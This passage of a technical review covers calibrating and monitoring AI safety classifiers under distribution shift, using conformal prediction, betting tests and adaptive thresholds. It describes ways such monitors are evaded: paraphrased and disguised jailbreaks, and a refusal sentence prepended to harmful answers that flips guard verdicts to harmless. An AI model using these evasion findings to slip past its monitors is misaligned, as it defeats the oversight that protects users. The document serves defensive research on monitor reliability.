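| 0.9 | Typed | 0.5 | 4/5 = 80% | 6.5/7 = 93% |

Without weights, the threshold is 0.5. With weights it drops to 0.2, because the lowest-scoring prompt belongs to the kind that has become common. If the new prompt were of a kind with weight 4, its own share would be 4/9, or 44%, and the monitor would have to flag it whatever its score.

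Unequal weights also reduce the effective size of the calibration set. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 25/8.5, so the four prompts are equivalent to about three equally weighted ones.

### Estimating the weights for text

The shares in the example came from counting attachments. For ordinary text, the operator has to estimate the ratio with a classifier, as Ai and Ren do, which is hard because there are so many possible prompts. If the classifier easily separates old prompts from new ones, the calibration prompts get tiny weights, new prompts get huge ones, and the monitor has to flag everything.

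Lin and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They train the classifier on a 384-number embedding of each prompt, and they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. The replacement prevents a single extreme weight from making the rule vacuous and gives one threshold for the whole batch. In the four-prompt example, the largest weight is 2, so the threshold is 0.2 for every new prompt. The calibration set must still somewhat resemble the new prompts. With a 5% target, their bounds imply the rule is always vacuous at an effective sample size below 19 and never vacuous above 361.

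They tested the method on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The task was to return a list of answers that includes the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects and for 16 open models. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs, and several fell below 90% on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and made severe failures rarer. It helped most on the pairs where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst and changed little where coverage was already sufficient. The lists became slightly longer. Other embedding models and classifiers gave similar results.

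This improves coverage in practice but does not guarantee 90%. Lin and colleagues prove a bound of 90% minus a term that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, and measuring that difference requires labels from the new subject. They also compare their method only with ordinary conformal prediction, not with other methods that adjust for a shift.

An embedding discards part of the text, so the assumption about labels is less likely to hold. Suppose the embedding places all chemistry questions close together. If attackers start disguising requests for poisons as chemistry homework, prompts in that region become more likely to be harmful, and the weights don't reflect this. Harmful prompts are also rare, so training a classifier on all traffic does little to make it detect a change among them.

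A preprint by Leong shows how the weights can fail on real safety classifiers. Leong calibrated four monitors (Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, and two smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) on 300 safe prompts, and used a simple classifier to distinguish old from new prompts by their embeddings. For every monitor except DeBERTa, the classifier separated the two sets perfectly, because the embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 numbers and there were only a few hundred prompts. Every calibration prompt then got the smallest weight the code allowed, and because the weights were all equal, the correction had no effect.

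No error message appeared, and the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which normally indicates good weights. But when the new prompts were paraphrased harmful requests, coverage with Llama Guard fell from 89% to 17.5%, against a target of 90%. Weighting raised it only to 19%. With DeBERTa, coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%, and weighting raised it to 78.5%.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, partly fixed the problem. On a set of public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% with Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% with ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers the weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they collapsed for both. Leong tested this fix on only one shift. The calibration prompts were all safe and the new prompts were all harmful, so the figures reflect changes in both wording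 and labels.

In a further experiment, Leong randomly split prompts from one source into "old" and "new" groups of unequal size and trained the same classifier on their Text-Moderation embeddings. It told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but did no better than chance on others. This suggests that an operator should test the classifier on held-out prompts, which takes little compute, and distrust the weights if nearly all of them equal the smallest allowed value.

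### An alarm when the allowance runs out

The operator needs a running test on labelled harmful prompts to tell whether the monitor still meets its target, since neither a radius nor a set of weights shows this. Checking the miss rate every day with an ordinary statistical test doesn't work, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and eventually one becomes almost certain.

A betting test avoids this. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the monitor misses more than 5% of harmful prompts. After each labelled harmful prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

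1 + 5 × (miss − 0.05),

where "miss" is 1 if the monitor missed the prompt and 0 if it caught it. A miss multiplies the wealth by 5.75, and a catch multiplies it by 0.75. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20.

If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the operator loses money on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a wealth starting at 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An operator who raises an alarm only when the wealth reaches 20 can therefore check it after every label, for as long as the monitor runs, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

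If the miss rate rises to 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.12 per label on average. Since ln 20 is about 3, the alarm takes about 25 labels. (The average over many runs is closer to 30, because the wealth crosses 20 only on a miss and usually overshoots.) The number 5 in the formula is the size of the bet, and it determines which failures the test can detect:

| Size of bet | After a miss | After a catch | Labels needed at 10% misses | At 20% | At 40% |
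|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.95 | × 0.95 | 145 | 32 | 13 |
| 3 | × 3.85 | × 0.85 | wealth shrinks | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | × 5.75 | × 0.75 | wealth shrinks | 25 | 6 |

With a bet of 5, the wealth tends to shrink when the miss rate is below about 14%, so a monitor that misses twice as many prompts as promised would probably never trigger the alarm. A small bet detects mild failures but takes longer to detect severe ones.

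*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) sets each bet automatically from earlier results. The bet rises when recent errors exceed the target and when they vary little. The guarantee holds for any such rule as long as each bet depends only on the past and stays below 1 divided by the target (20 for a 5% target). This cap keeps the wealth from going negative. The shift can be sudden or gradual and can affect the prompts, the labels or both. The guarantee requires only that the expected loss on each new case, given everything before it, has stayed within the target.

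The test is slow to detect a late shift because the wealth shrinks while the monitor works well. With a bet of 5 and a miss rate of 5%, it typically falls to about a hundred-millionth after 100 labels. If the miss rate then jumps to 20%, the alarm takes about 180 more labels instead of 25. Timans and colleagues reduce the delay by using only the most recent results, such as the last 50, though this makes false alarms more likely.

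The experiments used three streams of data, with a 10% target and a 10% limit on false alarms. One mixed ordinary photographs with a steadily growing share of house-number pictures, another contained satellite images from later years than the training images, and the third contained readings from a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. Simply tracking the average error rate gave many false alarms. The betting test kept them within the limit and closely followed the true error rate, though with a longer delay. None of the streams involved a language model, but the test uses only the sequence of losses, so it applies to a monitor unchanged.

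The researchers also ran a separate test for each candidate threshold, all at the same time, and kept a list of those that had not yet failed. The list shrank as the shift grew, and an empty list meant that no candidate was acceptable and the model itself needed updating. The limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

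A robust monitor's threshold is supposed to keep misses within 5% for every shift inside the radius, so an alarm, which signals strong evidence of a higher rate, suggests that the shift has exceeded the radius or that the calibration sample was unlucky. If the threshold misses 2% of prompts like those in the calibration set, an operator can get an earlier warning by running the betting test against 2% instead of 5%, which shows when the shift has begun to raise the miss rate toward the limit.

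The labels must come from a random sample of harmful prompts, including those the monitor missed. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, finding 25 harmful prompts takes about 25,000 reviews. A stronger model could do most of the reviews, but the test would then attribute that model's mistakes to the monitor.

### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

A test that tracks misses uses only whether each prompt scored below the threshold. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the rank of the score. For each new labelled case, it computes the share of calibration scores that are higher than the new score. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test bets that they will cluster near one end. A bet on low values multiplies the wealth by 1.4 when the share is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9.

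Such a test reacts to every change, including welcome ones. When Prinster and colleagues introduced a shift in medical spending data that increased the coverage of the predictions, the standard version of the test still raised an alarm. Their version uses the density-ratio weights when it ranks the scores, so a mild change in the mix of inputs no longer counts as evidence. It raises an alarm if the weights can't account for the change, either because the new inputs are too unlike the old ones or because the labels for the same inputs have changed.

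A second test uses only the inputs to tell these two causes apart, and it also determines when the weighting starts. If both tests give a strong signal, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. If only the main test does, the likely cause is a change in the labels. For a chatbot monitor, the first result would suggest calibrating on new kinds of prompt, and the second would suggest checking whether reviewers or policies have changed.

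The rank-based tests also detected changes quickly. On three tabular datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed, the weighted version raised an alarm after 116 to 190 cases on average, compared with 537 to 803 for an older betting test that tracks the error rate. Both tests had a 1% limit on false alarms. In a test on images, the weighted version ignored mild changes in brightness that set off the standard version, but raised an alarm when the change was severe. No experiment used a language model, and the paper lists large general-purpose models and AI agents as future work.

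Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the weighted ranks are always independent of each other, which the false alarm limit requires. The researchers later found a counterexample with only three observations and added the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. This condition holds for the specific shifts that the method adapts to, so the experiments remain valid. Chatbot users could violate the condition, for instance by rewording a request immediately after a refusal.

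### Alarms without labels

All of these tests for a rise in errors need labels. Leong used the same four classifiers to measure how well a monitor's scores can reveal a shift without labels. The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of the same size from the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) exceeds a limit set on 50 streams without a shift.

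Each test stream had 500 safe prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks or requests in Singlish. Leong ran 800 streams and counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the detector raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. The detector succeeded on 86.8% of the streams. With the shorter window, it took an average of 39.7 prompts to detect the change. It eventually raised an alarm on every stream, so the failures were false alarms, not missed shifts. False alarm rates on the streams without a change ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

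These figures come from an easy case, because the traffic switched from entirely safe prompts to mostly harmful ones. The detector could succeed just by detecting the jump in the share of harmful prompts, so its success doesn't show that the classifiers had become less accurate. One of the five shifts hid harmful passages inside long, harmless texts, but the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, the classifiers received only the harmless part, and the detector still raised alarms because the texts looked different.

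Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In a simulation where only some of the new prompts were harmful, the detector caught the change in 80% of streams only when harmful prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. A shift among harmful prompts that make up 0.1% of traffic is far below that threshold.

Ordinary traffic also triggers the detector. Leong replaced the uniform safe prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. With DeBERTa, the only classifier in this experiment, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran several of the experiments at a smaller scale than planned, describes some results as exploratory, and lists nineteen corrections to the previous version of the preprint.

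A label-free detector can still help an operator decide when to pay for labels. After a score alarm, the operator can have reviewers label a fresh random sample, then run a betting test on its harmful prompts to check whether the monitor is missing more of them than it should.

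## Updating the threshold after deployment

When a running test shows that a monitor misses more than 5% of harmful prompts, the operator can label a fresh set of prompts and calibrate again. Alternatively, the operator can adjust the threshold slightly after every label. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this method, which needs no radius and limits the long-run miss rate for any sequence of prompts. But reviewers have to label every harmful prompt soon after it arrives, including the ones the monitor missed. Later papers relax that requirement.

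### The rule and its bound

The monitor sets its threshold from the 999 harmful calibration scores as before, but at a working level *α*ₜ instead of a fixed 5%. Once reviewers have labelled the *t*-th harmful prompt, the level changes to

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − missₜ),

where *α* is the target, *γ* is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the monitor missed the prompt and 0 if it caught it. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a catch raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 catches to cancel one miss.

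The level starts at 5%, which puts the threshold at the 50th smallest score. One miss lowers the level to 4.05% and the threshold to the 40th smallest score. After six misses in a row, the level is −0.7%, and the monitor flags everything. Every harmful prompt then counts as a catch, which raises the level, and after about 15 catches it is above zero again. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor blocks about 15,000 prompts before the level recovers.

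The bound follows from this behaviour at the extremes. Below zero the monitor cannot miss, so the level can only rise. Above 1 it flags nothing, so the level can only fall. The level therefore always stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. Adding up all the updates over *T* harmful prompts gives

number of misses = *αT* + (*α*₁ − *α*ₜ₊₁)/*γ*, with *t* = *T*.

Because the last term is limited, Gibbs and Candès obtain

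|average miss rate − *α*| ≤ (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*γT*).

For 10,000 harmful prompts, the right-hand side is 0.96/100, or 0.0096, so the average miss rate is between about 4% and 6%. For 1,000 prompts, the gap can be as large as 9.6 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

The formula gives the same bound for too many misses as for too few, but the equation for the number of misses gives a tighter bound on too many, which is the side that matters for safety. The final level is never below −0.01, so the misses can exceed 5% of the harmful prompts by at most six, however long the stream. The monitor may also miss up to 96 fewer prompts than the target allows, but it then often raises extra false alarms.

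The argument does not depend on the distribution of the prompts or on the score, so a developer can retrain the classifier or replace the calibration set halfway through without losing the bound. Ordinary conformal prediction requires a fixed score. Cauchois and colleagues set their robust threshold using one cautious level chosen in advance. Gibbs and Candès instead estimate the level needed for the current data, which is possible only because labels keep arriving.

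They tested the rule on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target, and highlight four of the 12 stocks they used. For those four, a fixed level gave coverage far from 90% over some two-year periods, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

They used a step size of 0.005. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the threshold jump more, as the table shows for the running example.

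| Step | Largest gap over 10,000 harmful prompts | Level after one miss | Misses in a row before the monitor flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5 points | 4.9% | 52 |
| 0.005 | 1.9 points | 4.5% | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 points | 4.05% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 points | 0.25% | 2 |

The least stable monitor therefore has the best bound on long-run average error. Gibbs and Candès also analyse the error at individual times, where the best step size grows with the square root of how much the right level changes from one case to the next.

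### Labels that arrive late

Reviewers may need days to label a prompt. Suppose each label arrives 100 harmful prompts late, and attackers discover a jailbreak that evades the monitor unless it flags every prompt. The monitor would miss six jailbreak prompts if labels were immediate. With the delay, it misses 100 before the first correction arrives and five more before the level drops below zero.

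The labels for those 105 misses keep arriving while the monitor is already flagging everything. They push the level down to about −0.95, and each catch raises it by only 0.0005. The monitor goes on flagging everything for about 2,000 harmful prompts, which could mean two million prompts of ordinary traffic. Over the whole episode, the miss rate is almost exactly 5%. The operator could stop the level from falling below zero, but the monitor would then never make up for the extra misses, and the bound would no longer hold.

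How much a delay weakens the bound depends on the method's update rule. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a version in which each new level is an update of the level used for the most recently labelled prompt. With a delay of 100, prompt 101 uses the level updated from prompt 1, and prompt 102 uses the level updated from prompt 2. The levels therefore form 100 separate sequences, each updated with 1% of the labels. The bound grows by a factor of 100, so for 10,000 prompts and a step of 0.01 it allows a gap of 96 percentage points.

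Keeping a single threshold and correcting it whenever a label arrives works much better. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove that the gap is then at most

*B*/(*ηT*) + (*d* + 1)/*T*,

where the scores run from 0 to *B*, *η* is the step and *d* is the longest delay. Here the rule moves the threshold itself rather than the level. For scores between 0 and 1 and the same step and delay, the gap is about 2 points. The delay adds to the bound instead of multiplying it.

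The bounds do not show whether a late label is still informative. El Halabi and Brandt use the ratio between the delay and the time over which past errors help to predict future ones. This ratio explained performance well in simulations where the correlation between errors faded at a steady rate, but less well when the size of the errors varied over time or the data switched between regimes. For a chatbot, a week's delay may matter little if attackers use the same tricks for months, but if a trick lasts three days, the labels correct the threshold for attacks that have already stopped.

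Reviewers can also keep only a limited number of cases open at once. Wang and Simeone choose at random how long to wait for each label, then give more weight to the labels that do arrive. In theory, the number of open cases needed to match the convergence rate of unlimited tracking grows only with the logarithm of *T*/*d*. For 10,000 prompts (*T*) and delays of up to 100 (*d*), this suggests about five. But the constants are large, and with five open cases the bound still allows a gap of about 15 points between the average loss and the target. In their experiments, which included question answering but no safety monitor, the average loss came close to the target.

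### An average over time

The bound limits how many harmful prompts the monitor misses, but not when it misses them. Suppose 900 crude attacks in a row score near the top, and the monitor catches every one. The level rises from 5% to 50%, so the threshold moves up to the middle of the calibration scores. If the undetectable jailbreak appears now, the monitor misses 53 prompts in a row before it flags everything. The overall miss rate is still 5.6%, because it includes the 900 earlier catches. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) gives the same warning about long-run coverage in general.

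An operator may want misses to stay within 5% of the harmful prompts so far at all times, not just in the long run. Liu (2026) studies this stricter requirement in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*. To meet it, the monitor must flag everything until the 20th harmful prompt, because one miss among 19 is already more than 5%. Adaptive conformal inference can meet the requirement if the level starts at −0.0095 instead of 5%. The monitor then begins by flagging everything for about 20 harmful prompts.

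Liu proves that some extra caution is unavoidable even when the data never shift and the method knows their distribution exactly. This caution is measured by the total extra size of the prediction sets, which for a monitor would correspond to extra false alarms. The smallest achievable total grows with the logarithm of *T* if the operator evaluates it only at a date known in advance, and with the cube root of *T* if its expected value must stay low at every point. Both grow more slowly than the number of prompts, so the average extra size per prompt shrinks.

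*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) also aims for a limit that holds at every moment, for a language model that one organisation runs under a fixed error budget. The method keeps a betting test for each candidate threshold and uses the largest one that has passed. Unlike Timans and colleagues, who use separate tests, Khosravi divides the allowed failure probability among the candidates, so the operator can switch between them.

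The long-run bound also holds for a useless monitor. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that random prediction sets satisfy it, provided that the method includes every label at level 0 and none at level 1. Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, note that adaptive methods generally do not guarantee the size of their prediction sets. A monitor that uses these methods therefore has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, so a weak score still needs retraining.

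### Retraining as well as recalibrating

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for simulated cars. Like the predictive monitors of Zhao and colleagues, it subtracts a margin from a forecast rule score, which here measures how well a car keeps clear of obstacles over its next five time steps. But it also updates the level of the margin after each time step, with a 10% target and a step size of 0.005. It needs no separate labeling, because the true rule score can be computed from the car's actual path five time steps later.

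The monitor also saves the cases it predicted badly. The researchers group these cases into clusters and train a new predictor on each. At each step, the monitor uses the predictor whose training cases most resemble the current situation. The original predictor remains available so that the system can still handle familiar situations.

One car drove down a hallway using distance measurements from 21 laser beams, and the researchers removed beams or added noise. The other drove on a track with up to five more cars after training with only one. The table gives the share of violations each monitor caught, then the share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over ten trials.

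| Method | Five beams missing | Noisy beams | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no margin | 48%, 100% | 79%, 97% | 82%, 71% |
| Ordinary conformal margin | 56%, 85% | 90%, 79% | 90%, 67% |
| Robust margin | 45%, 87% | 63%, 87% | 77%, 71% |
| Adaptive margin | 56%, 92% | 96%, 61% | 97%, 54% |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 94%, 76% | 98%, 79% | 98%, 59% |

The adaptive margin raised detection for the noisy beams and the crowded track but also caused more false alarms, and retraining recovered some of the lost precision. With five beams missing, the adaptive margin alone detected only 56% of violations, even though it met its long-run guarantee. That guarantee covers every time step, and the car is in no danger on most of them. Retraining raised detection to 94% but lowered precision.

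The robust margin did badly partly because the estimated total variation distances exceeded the 10% error allowance in every shifted setting, so no valid robust margin existed. The researchers instead used radii of 0.08 and 0.03, the largest that their calibration sets allowed. The robust margin also caught fewer violations than the ordinary one, which is odd because a wider margin on the same calibration data can only add alarms. The results varied a lot between trials, so the comparison with the robust method is less reliable than the gain from retraining.

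*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a language model guardrail that treats unfamiliar jailbreaks as out-of-distribution inputs and trains on them after deployment. Llama Guard's success rate fell to as low as 12% on jailbreaks absent from its training data. AdaptiveGuard identified 96% of unfamiliar attacks as out-of-distribution and blocked all of them after a median of two updates. Its F1 score on familiar data, which combines precision and recall, was 85% afterwards, compared with 80% for Llama Guard after the same kind of updates. AdaptiveGuard retrains the guardrail without calibrating a threshold, so it does not guarantee a limit on either error rate.

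### When only some prompts get a label

The adaptive rule fails if reviewers check only flagged prompts, because they never see a miss. The level rises by 0.0005 with each harmful prompt they find and never falls, so the threshold keeps rising while the recorded miss rate stays at zero. After 1,900 such prompts, the level would reach 100% and the monitor would flag nothing.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) shows a similar failure in a simulation where the system's own choices determined which outcomes were logged. Over 20,000 rounds, the adaptive rule kept the error rate in the log almost exactly on target, while the error rate over all cases moved further from the target as the shift grew. Dividing each logged error by the probability that it would be logged brought the results close to those of a method with full information.

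Reviewers could check every flagged prompt and a random 1% of the rest. Each miss they find then counts as 100 misses and lowers the level by 0.95 instead of 0.0095. A single miss would take the level from 5% to −90%, and the monitor would flag everything until about 1,800 more harmful prompts had arrived. A step 100 times smaller avoids this, but the operator then needs 100 times as many harmful prompts for the same bound. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extended online conformal methods to labels that appear only with some probability, for systems that learn from a human expert.

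### Predict or ask

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study an even more restrictive setting. For each prompt, the monitor can either predict or request the correct label, but not both, so nobody checks its predictions. This resembles a deployment in which a low-compute monitor handles most prompts and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model.

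Their classifier gives a probability to each of 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. The prediction is a set containing every label whose probability is within a margin *m* of the highest one. A margin of 0 gives only the most likely label, and a margin of 1 gives all 14. The algorithm starts with a fixed list of margins and learns which ones to use:

1. With a small probability *ε*, it asks for the correct label and makes no prediction.
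2. Otherwise, it picks a margin at random, favouring those with high running totals (the probability is proportional to e to the power of *η* times the total), and outputs the set.
3. When it has asked for a label, it works out the reward that each margin would have earned. The reward is 0 if the set would have left out the correct label and 1 − *m*(1 − *β*) if it would have included it. The setting *β*, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the algorithm favours coverage over small sets.
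4. It adds 1 − (1 − reward)/*ε* to each margin's total after asking for a label, and 1 after making a prediction.

The last step makes each margin's total correct on average. For example, if *ε* is 5% and a margin would earn 0.85 on every prompt, its total changes by −2 on one prompt in 20 and by +1 on the other 19, an average of 0.85 per prompt. Each label updates every margin's total, including those of margins the algorithm has never used.

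The coverage bound follows from comparing the algorithm with the best single margin. A margin of 1 always covers the correct label and earns *β* each time, so the best margin earns at least *βT* over *T* prompts. The algorithm earns at most 1 for each prompt it covers and nothing for the others, so the number of prompts it covers is at least *βT* minus its shortfall against the best margin. With *ε* = *T*^(−1/3), *η* = *T*^(−2/3)·√ln|*M*| and a list of |*M*| margins, the expected shortfall is at most *T*^(2/3)·(2√ln|*M*| + 1). Dividing by *T* gives

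expected coverage ≥ *β* − (2√ln|*M*| + 1)/*T*^(1/3).

Prompts on which the algorithm requests a label count as uncovered. For 6,404 prompts and 32 margins, the second term is 4.72/18.57, or about 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 takes roughly 840,000 prompts, because the term is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of prompts. The algorithm would request about 345 labels for 6,404 prompts and 8,900 for 840,000. These figures are for expected coverage, averaged over the algorithm's random choices. A version of the bound that holds with 95% confidence allows a gap of about 0.77 for the 6,404 prompts, so it guarantees very little coverage.

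### The test on safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of plain prompts and adversarial rewrites, which disguise a request to get past a safeguard. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, only on 10,719 plain prompts. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 0.785 on plain prompts and 0.591 on adversarial ones. They then ran the algorithm ten times on a stream of 8,584 plain prompts and ten times on a stream of 6,404 adversarial ones, requesting labels for about 5% of the prompts.

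Coverage stayed above the bound throughout, but the sets had to be larger for adversarial prompts to reach the same coverage. With *β* at 0.75 and a list of eight margins, coverage on adversarial prompts was 77.6%, with an average of 5.75 labels per set. With 64 margins, the average fell to 2.99 labels and coverage to 72.1%, still well above the 48% or so that the bound guarantees. Longer lists made little difference.

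Skalse and colleagues also compared their algorithm with adaptive conformal inference, which received the correct label after every prediction and used 2,141 plain prompts for calibration. At similar coverage, adaptive conformal inference gave smaller prediction sets. They call the gap surprisingly small, given that their algorithm used about a twentieth of the labels. They compared the whole tradeoff between coverage and set size because one method's target and the other's *β* mean different things.

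Covering a prompt's risk label is different from detecting that the prompt is harmful. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever the set contains any of the 13 risk labels. It would then miss a harmful prompt only if the set contained nothing but the safe label, so it would still catch some harmful prompts whose correct label is missing from the set. A safe prompt would raise a false alarm whenever its set included a risk label, which would probably happen often with three labels per set. The researchers do not report the rate of missed harmful prompts or the rate of false alarms.

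The method would also learn slowly on ordinary traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, 345 randomly chosen labels would include a harmful prompt only about a third of the time, and 8,900 labels would include about nine. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing which prompts to label cannot improve the guarantee in the worst case. Late labels also weaken the bound. When labels arrive up to eight prompts late, they run eight copies of the algorithm in turn, which doubles the gap.

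A variant of the algorithm estimates its own coverage from the labels it requests and adjusts *β* accordingly. On image data, this brought coverage closer to the target and made the sets smaller, but the researchers do not prove that coverage converges to the target.

The guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, who may know the classifier and the algorithm in full but must choose every prompt before the stream begins. It therefore does not cover a user who rewords a request after seeing the monitor's response.

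## Testing a monitor on kinds of prompt it was not calibrated on

Withholding one kind of prompt from calibration shows, before launch, how a monitor performs on a kind it was not calibrated on. It can also help an operator choose the radius. A random split of the labelled data cannot show how the monitor handles a new kind, because every kind of prompt ends up on both sides. If the error rate on the withheld kind is high, the threshold may no longer fit, and a new threshold set on prompts of that kind will fix the problem. Alternatively, the score may no longer rank harmful prompts above safe ones, in which case no threshold will help.

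### Running the test

Suppose a developer has labelled prompts from ten families of attack, along with safe prompts of similar kinds. The test has six steps:

1. Choose what to withhold. It can be an attack family, a language, all inputs above a certain length, or a set of tools that the agent has not used before. Remove near-copies of the withheld prompts from the rest.
2. Set the threshold on the remaining groups and freeze it.
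3. Count the missed detections among the withheld harmful prompts and the false alarms among safe prompts of the same kind.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other random draws of calibration prompts, then withhold the next group.
5. Report the error rates for every group as well as the average, and how much they vary between draws.
6. Set a second threshold on half of the withheld group, and compare the two thresholds on the other half.

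Withholding a group of prompts from calibration alone tests only the threshold, because the score may have been trained on that group. To test the score as well, the developer has to keep the group out of training and out of design choices such as which layer a probe reads.

A high miss rate on a withheld family does not contradict a robust guarantee, because no useful radius covers a complete switch to a new family. We can use it to calculate what share of harmful prompts the new family can make up before the guarantee fails. If the monitor misses a share *a* of familiar harmful prompts and a larger share *m* of the new family, the overall miss rate reaches 5% when the new family makes up (0.05 − *a*)/(*m* − *a*) of harmful prompts. If *a* is 2% and *m* is 20%, the new family can make up about 17% of harmful prompts.

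### Reading the counts

A monitor that misses none of 100 withheld prompts may still have a true miss rate of nearly 3%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of no misses in 100 prompts would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. The exact upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is 2.95%.

When a monitor is tested on several families of prompts, the worst result can look bad by chance. Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is 5% on every family, and the developer tests ten families with 50 prompts each. Each family has a 10.4% chance of five or more misses, so the chance that at least one of the ten has that many is 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or about two in three. The worst family will therefore usually have a measured miss rate of 10% or more. If the developer instead suspects a family only when the monitor misses at least eight of its 50 prompts, the chance of wrongly suspecting any of the ten is about 3%.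 The developer can also retest the worst family on new prompts.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one jailbreak collection whose 500 prompts share a single harmful request and differ mainly in the odd string at the end. They therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. On Llama-2, the detector caught 11.2% of the new prompts and 11.4% of the originals, so the low detection rate did not depend on that one request.

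Agents raise a similar problem because they may try the same task several times. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the task has a 40% chance of at least one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore recommends first deciding what counts as one case, then calibrating on the highest score in each case, much as Schirmer and colleagues do for the steps of an output.

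### What a random split hides

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much random splits overstate a monitor's performance. It used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, covering jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin withheld one dataset at a time from training, the AUROC over all the withheld prompts was 0.912. On three other models, the AUROC dropped by between 8 and 16.5 points.

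Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. A classifier trained on the probe's inputs to identify the dataset was right 89% of the time. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, failed to close the gap, and the best gained 0.7 points.

The results also varied widely between datasets and models. For six datasets with official test sets, withholding the whole dataset lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one withheld set of attacks on agents, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer who swaps the underlying model must therefore repeat the test.

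Some of these errors come from the threshold. Fomin used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.4% of the Dolly instructions but 17.4% of a collection of company emails when it had not trained on them. The overall AUROC also combines scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, so it can fall even if each probe still ranks its own prompts well.

Testing on held-out datasets does not reveal a shortcut that all the datasets share. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in guard models, which classify a model's answers as harmful or harmless. In WildGuardMix, the collection that Skalse and colleagues used, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". A guard can therefore learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, even when the answer goes on to give harmful instructions.

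To test for this, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 otherwise unchanged harmful answers. For 37.7% of the answers, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of WildGuard, a guard trained on this collection, from harmful to harmless. Three neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%, which rules out the possibility that any added text confuses the guard. For two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers, the rate with refusal sentences was about 5%, close to their rates with neutral sentences.

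Feng and colleagues reduced the effect by switching off a small set of components inside the guards. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers that a refusal sentence could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and accuracy on unmodified answers changed little. They did not change the thresholds, so the experiment does not show how much a lower threshold would have helped.

### Long inputs and long conversations

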